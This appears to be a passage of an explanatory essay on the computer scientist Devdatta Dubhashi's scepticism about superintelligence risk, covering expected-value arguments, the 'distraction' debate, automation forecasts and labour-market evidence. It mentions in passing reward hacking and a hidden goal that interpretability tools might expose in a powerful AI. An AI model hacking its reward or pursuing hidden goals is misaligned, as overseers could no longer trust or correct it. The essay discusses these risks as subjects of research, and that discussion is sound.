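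If p is one in a thousand, the research saves 80,000 lives on average, so it is a better use of the money than certainly saving 10,000 people from some present harm. If p is one in a million, the research saves only 80 lives on average and is far worse. The two are equal when p is one in 8,000, so a sceptic who calls the probability "exceedingly small" needs to be confident that it is below that.

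Such confidence is hard to get from a single argument, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. They worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and their main example was the safety of particle colliders. An argument gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

p = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

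Say the sceptic's argument, if sound, makes the disaster a one-in-a-million event. Allow a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the probability is one in a hundred:

p = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

This brings p back to one in a thousand, and almost all of that comes from the chance that the sceptic is mistaken. Even physicists make such mistakes. Ord and colleagues report that an American collider ran for five years on a safety argument with a gap in it, which Bostrom and one other person noticed. The argument took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it.

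One objection is that invented figures can justify anything. If one in a thousand seems too high, an advocate can choose a smaller probability and a bigger disaster, and their product will still be enormous. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and Dubhashi's black hole example was a version of it. Ord and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But there is no plausible mechanism, and holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Bostrom had at least described a mechanism by which superintelligence could cause a disaster.

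The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He holds that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Emergency rooms work like this, treating many people for heart attacks they aren't having to miss as few real ones as possible. In 1986 NASA pressed for the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' warnings about seals in cold weather, and seven people died. Price therefore puts the burden of proof on those who would set the AI risk aside. He is discussing what to prepare for, whereas Häggström, who asked only for an equal burden, was discussing what to believe.

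Dubhashi and Lappin's better reply concerns the other invented number, the 0.01. They had said that a response requires understanding the technology. If nobody knows which research would help, that number is zero, and the programme saves no one however large p is. It could be negative if safety research made powerful AI arrive sooner. This was a serious objection when much of the work on superintelligence was philosophical and had little to do with modern machine learning. But the paper they praised had already proposed experiments on oversight and reward hacking, so useful research was possible without a reliable estimate of the risk. They were right to ask for evidence and a workable plan, but wrong to treat a risk nobody had estimated reliably as if it were low.

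### Does the future risk distract from present harm?

Häggström reports that Dubhashi and Lappin considered the worry about superintelligence a useless distraction. Many others have since made the same complaint, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2021 urged readers of *The Washington Post* to stop worrying about evil superintelligence and look at what AI was already doing to jobs and democracy. Scott Alexander, of the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that a present danger is no evidence against a future one. Climate change contributes to hurricanes now, for example, but that doesn't mean it cannot cause famines by 2100. Alexander's criticism applies less to Dubhashi and Lappin, who gave technical reasons for their doubts before they turned to jobs.

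Alexander also thought the two kinds of work help each other. A method for seeing how an algorithm reaches its decisions could explain a parole recommendation today and expose a hidden goal in a more powerful system later. Money given out of fear of superintelligence also helped to fund the practical research that Dubhashi and Lappin preferred. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had a grant from the programme that Musk's $10 million largely paid for.

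Whether this is typical is an empirical question, and Häggström treats it as one in his 2024 essay. Total attention to AI's dangers may be fixed, so that attention to extinction leaves less for bias or privacy, or alarm about extinction may increase the total. He cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and funding for present harms rose in 2023 after a wave of publicity about extinction, though too much else happened that year to establish the cause. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people were more willing to support action on the everyday risks after reading about the larger ones. Häggström, who says he leans towards the safety side, calls the evidence inconclusive.

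Better evidence came the next year from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

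This is good evidence about what members of the public think just after reading a few headlines. Dubhashi and Lappin, however, were appealing to government planners and technologists, whose time is limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise argues that researchers with scarce resources should deal with the more urgent harms first, and a survey of newspaper readers cannot settle whether that is right. Present harms may also be the better subject for a public campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is close at hand, such as losing a job, while warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement.

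In 2024 Häggström still hoped that the two camps would unite against those who want to develop AI as fast as possible, but by 2026 he was less confident. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* he writes that one camp fears AI because it is too stupid and the other because it is becoming too clever. Dubhashi does not fit neatly into the first camp, because he and Lappin put mass unemployment at the top of their list of dangers, and machines can take over the work of accountants and lawyers only if they become good at it.

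## Which dangers has Dubhashi called real?

In the last part of their 2017 article, Dubhashi and Lappin called the automation of people's work a "very real and substantive threat". They wrote that automation had intensified in recent years and now affected educated professionals, from accountants to medical and legal consultants. They warned that up to half of the jobs in Western economies such as the United States and Sweden could disappear within a few decades. They expected the gap to widen between the people who designed, built, sold and owned the systems and everyone else, and said governments had no plausible plan for the upheaval. They relied mostly on two popular books, *The Second Machine Age* (2014) by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee and *Rise of the Robots* (2015) by Martin Ford.

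### Where the 50% came from

Dubhashi and Lappin credited the figure only to "various reports". The American part almost certainly goes back to Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, who put about 47% of US employment at risk. The two Oxford researchers first asked machine learning specialists which of 70 occupations computers could take over completely. They described each occupation by features such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs, and trained a statistical classifier on the 70 examples. The classifier then gave each of 702 occupations a probability p of automation, and the 47% is a simple ratio:

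share at risk = workers in occupations with p above 0.7 ÷ all workers

The Swedish part probably comes from *Vartannat jobb automatiseras inom 20 år* ("Every other job will be automated within 20 years"), published in 2014 by Stiftelsen för strategisk forskning, a research foundation that was funding one of Dubhashi's projects at the time. The foundation's head, Lars Hultman, and the economist Stefan Fölster announced the result in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. According to Wahl's summary in *Vartannat yrke försvinner*, they applied the analysis of 702 occupations to the Swedish labour market and found that machines could do more than half of the jobs. Both figures therefore come from the same method, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

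Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many jobs employers would automate. Their results also fit badly with the claim about professionals. They gave accountants a 94% probability of being automatable, but lawyers 3.5% and physicians 0.4%, and found that risk generally fell as pay and education rose. Dubhashi and Lappin went beyond their likely source on this point, but later research came closer to their view. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated which work language models could speed up, and found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed.

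The main criticism of the 47% is that it counts whole occupations. *Automatisering av arbete*, a report from SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions, accepts that close to half of all work could be automated, but adds that machines can take over few occupations completely and most only partly. Melanie Arntz and colleagues had made the same point in a 2016 study for the OECD, using surveys of what individual workers do. For instance, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only about a quarter of these clerks work without teamwork or face-to-face contact. Using the survey data, Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Their study came out before Dubhashi and Lappin's article, which does not mention it.

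But the 9% figure is not a forecast of job losses either. If ten clerks each spend half their time on tasks a machine can do, the machine cannot do any clerk's whole job, but five clerks could do the remaining work. Whether the other five keep their jobs depends largely on whether customers want more of the service once it is cheaper.

In 2018, the Stockholm School of Economics' *Few jobs can be completely replaced by new technologies* gave another reason for calm by listing creativity, problem solving and complex communication among the tasks that machines could hardly do. That reason is much weaker now, because language models do a good deal of all three.

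### Do new jobs always appear?

Dubhashi and Lappin knew the standard objection that new technology has always created jobs as well as destroyed them. Farm workers who lost their jobs eventually found work in factories. In the United States, agriculture's share of employment fell from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000 without a matching rise in unemployment.

They gave two reasons why this time might be different. The first, from Brynjolfsson and McAfee, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, which affects many parts of the economy at once. This reason is weak by itself, because employment survived steam power and electricity, which were general-purpose technologies too. The second and more important reason is the argument by Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Ford that no form of employment is immune to intelligent machines. Displaced farm workers could move to factories because tractors could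 not do factory work. If AI can learn new jobs as quickly as people can, the historical pattern gives little reason to expect that displaced workers will find other work.

Their third authority, the MIT economist David Autor, offers them doubtful support. They cited him for the deep structural changes that technology has caused, and he has documented how it thinned out mid-level jobs. But in "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?" (2015) he argued that commentators exaggerate how far machines replace people, and forget that machines also make people's remaining tasks more valuable. Autor later co-chaired an MIT task force on the future of work. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) recounts that in its interim report of September 2019, the task force called it an exaggeration that AI would soon wipe out major parts of the workforce. It was more concerned about the poor quality of many jobs, especially for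 people without college degrees.

Other reviews from before ChatGPT were similarly reassuring. Frontier Economics' *How Covid-19 work disruptions can help us prepare for AI* draws on the consultancy's 2018 review of 160 studies and reports that new work generally makes up for the jobs lost to automation "sooner or later". Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish public employment service, expected machines to take over 21% of working hours within ten years, equal to just over a million jobs. It also expected 1.3 million new jobs by 2030, partly because an ageing population needs more care.

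But "sooner or later" can be a long time. British output per worker grew steadily in the first decades of the nineteenth century while wages hardly moved, and many of the weavers who lost their trade did not live to see the recovery. Dubhashi and Lappin were chiefly worried about this kind of transition. A net gain in jobs by 2030 would not resolve that worry if, for example, a 50-year-old accountant who loses their job cannot retrain as a nurse.

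### Chess teams and Watson

They did see one hopeful possibility, a partnership between people and machines, which they took from the journalist John Markoff. Their first example was chess. They wrote that the strongest player was a team of people using computers, rather than a person or a computer alone. This idea became popular after a 2005 tournament in which two American amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers.

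It was probably out of date by 2017. That December, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours and then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 of 100 games and drawing the rest. Today's programs are stronger still. In correspondence chess, where players may consult them for days, nearly all top-level games end in draws, so the human partner has little to add.

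The second example, IBM's Watson, fared worse. Watson had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM was selling it as an assistant for doctors. In the month the article appeared, the press reported on an audit of a Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The center had spent $62 million on a cancer adviser and then shelved it. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

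Better systems have since allowed tests of the general claim that doctor and machine together do better than either alone. In a 2024 trial with 50 American physicians, those who could use the language model GPT-4 diagnosed written cases hardly better than those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. The same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. If this pattern persists, partnership will lose its advantage in one field after another as AI improves. Dubhashi and Lappin had recommended partnership only for the "short to medium term" and denied that it would be enough.

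### Weapons, bias and stupid machines

Dubhashi wrote about the dangers again four years later, alone and with a longer list. *AI futures* (Dubhashi, 2021) reviewed three books for *Communications of the ACM*: *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Android Dreams* by the computer scientist Toby Walsh and *Artificial Intelligence* by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. All three writers warn of autonomous weapons. Walsh and Mitchell also fear job losses, biased systems that make decisions about people and, like Bundy, what Dubhashi calls "super stupid machines". Dubhashi preferred Walsh and Mitchell's "down-to-earth approach".

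Tegmark had called AI a more imminent threat to humanity's existence than climate change. Dubhashi thought this close to irresponsible and scathingly suggested that Tegmark take up a career in science fiction films. He repeated the 2017 contrast with climate science and called the fears about AI "purely speculative". He also borrowed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that if an imagined technology is far enough beyond anything that exists, nobody knows its limits, so nobody can show that a claim about it is false. This is true, but it counts equally against confident claims that such a technology won't arrive.

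Walsh had guessed that making AlphaGo play even decent chess would take considerable human effort. About a year after Walsh's book, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess without any human games to learn from. In the review, Dubhashi remarked on "the perils of forecasting", then continued to treat superintelligence as a distant prospect, as Walsh and Mitchell did.

### The wrong kind of AI

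In *Can Universities Combat the 'Wrong Kind of AI'?*, Dubhashi (2022) described the problem with automation more sharply, using a phrase from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) write that companies can use AI to automate tasks that people do, or to create new tasks in which people are productive. The wrong kind concentrates on automation, and they think recent technology has leaned too far that way.

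The difference shows up in wages. In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they perform:

total wages = share of tasks done by people × output

In an invented example, people do 60% of the tasks and output is 100, so wages total 60. Machines then take over another 5% of the tasks, leaving people with 55%. If the machines are only slightly better than the workers they replace, output might rise to 103, and wages fall to 0.55 × 103, or about 57. If the machines are much better and output rises to 110, wages rise slightly to 60.5. If new tasks also bring people's share back to 60%, wages reach 66. The worst case for workers is therefore mediocre automation, such as a telephone menu that replaces a receptionist and barely works. One of the better uses Acemoglu and Restrepo propose is software that shows teachers what each pupil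 finds difficult, which would give teachers more to do. According to Chalmers, Dubhashi took part in a project on intelligent systems for education in 2020.

Dubhashi expected automation to speed up after the Covid-19 pandemic. He wrote that people arguing about how many jobs AI will eliminate must also consider what is happening to the jobs that exist. His focus had shifted since 2017, when he presented mass unemployment as the main danger, and his view was now closer to that of Autor's task force.

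Automation can make a job worse without eliminating it, and employment statistics would not record a loss. *Between Dystopia and Utopia*, a contribution to *Boston Review*'s 2021 forum on how to redirect AI, describes Amazon warehouse workers who had to pick a set number of items in a set time. Many wore knee supports or wrist guards, and some skipped meals and toilet breaks to keep up. Robots did whatever they could, and people did the small, fiddly tasks left over.

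Dubhashi concluded that universities should lead the resistance. Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of the market suggests why leadership would have to come from outside it. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their argument, companies favour automation because machines cost less than workers and because powerful firms such as Tesla value it for its own sake. The American government used to steer research through partnerships with industry but now spends less on them. Acemoglu and Restrepo admit that they "lack definitive evidence" that money is going to the wrong kind of AI, but they see no reason to expect the market to strike the right balance. Universities employ many researchers who do not have to sell a product. Boston Review's forum *Redesigning AI* includes an essay with a similar message, that the frontier of AI science belongs in universities.

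The frontier has since moved further away from universities. According to Stanford's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Robbins, in *Universities would prefer not to*, observes that the race to build the best models has bypassed higher education almost entirely. A university that cannot afford the computers cannot redirect the technology by building it, but it may have more influence through its students. ISRF's *No, AI Won’t Take Your Job—If Universities Do Theirs* argues that universities must help educate people who can choose and control how they use technology at work. This role is more modest than the leadership Dubhashi had in mind, but more realistic.

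### What has happened to work

Dubhashi and Lappin's forecast covered the next few decades and could still come true, but the overall figures for its first eight years showed little sign of it. The United States had over ten million more jobs in 2025 than in early 2017, and unemployment stayed below 5% throughout 2025. Accounting was one of the professions the article named, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.4 million accountants and auditors in 2016 and almost 1.6 million in 2024. In Sweden, Arbetsförmedlingen's *Kompetensutvecklingen på arbetsmarknaden till år 2030* reports that employment grew in the 2000s alongside investment in automation, and that occupations seem to change more often than they disappear. Swedish unemployment approached 9% in 2025, but a long economic slump is a likelier cause than AI.

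The best evidence for Dubhashi and Lappin's view comes from Brynjolfsson, one of the economists they relied on. In August 2025, he and two Stanford colleagues published a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where people mainly use AI to automate tasks and did not appear where they mainly use it as an aid, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's distinction would predict. The researchers tried to allow for other causes by comparing workers within the same firm, but AI's effect is still hard to isolate because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose in the same period.

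A Danish study from the same year found no such effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect on pay or hours larger than 1%. The two studies are compatible, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of its existing staff. *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong*, published in Times Higher Education in August 2026, similarly describes fewer entry-level hires but very little automation so far.

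Acemoglu himself expects the change to be small. Fast Company Middle East's *Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is solving the wrong problems* cites his projection that generative AI would automate only about 4.6% of tasks in a decade. He reached it in 2024 by multiplying two estimates:

20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating ≈ 4.6%

Both numbers can go out of date. The first reflects what models could do in 2023, and the second comes from a study of the cost of computer vision. Programming has already changed. In *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I. Human Work Force*, a discussion with Acemoglu, one speaker describes how programmers went from writing code to managing engineering tasks within a few months. Acemoglu doubted that 100 million Americans could work as managers of machines.

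Some evidence also supports Dubhashi and Lappin's forecast about wealth. Workers received about 54% of American business income in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its records in 1947. But the decline started around 2000, so AI can explain at most the latest part of it.

### After ChatGPT

The Gothenburg dispute resumed in 2023, when Häggström faced a new opponent. That March, Häggström signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. An opinion article in the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* accused him of scaremongering. *AI*, a report on the dispute in the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal, names one of the article's writers as Moa Johansson, who, like Dubhashi, works in data science and AI at Chalmers. The report does not mention Dubhashi.

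Johansson told the magazine that ChatGPT was "nowhere near general intelligence" and that making a neural network bigger would not necessarily produce superintelligence. She wanted attention on false information, fraud, political manipulation and the energy the models consume. She did not list unemployment, the main danger of 2017. Häggström thought general AI would most likely arrive within a decade, though he conceded it might be 20 or 30 years away. He called for an international ban on research into it. Both wanted legislation, but Häggström thought the European Union's AI Act would be obsolete before it took effect.

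In a later paper, "Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models" (2024), Lappin rejected both the claim that these models have general intelligence and the claim that they merely parrot their training text. He thought many critics underestimated how much the models can infer, though he also saw serious limits in how they learn. Dubhashi has not publicly endorsed these conclusions.

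Dubhashi has made no known public statement on superintelligence since the 2021 review, and Chalmers lists no opinion article of his after 2022. His research has moved closer to the abilities he once found missing from AI. In 2026 he began a four-year project, "Learning Abstractions for Mathematics", with funding from the Swedish Research Council.
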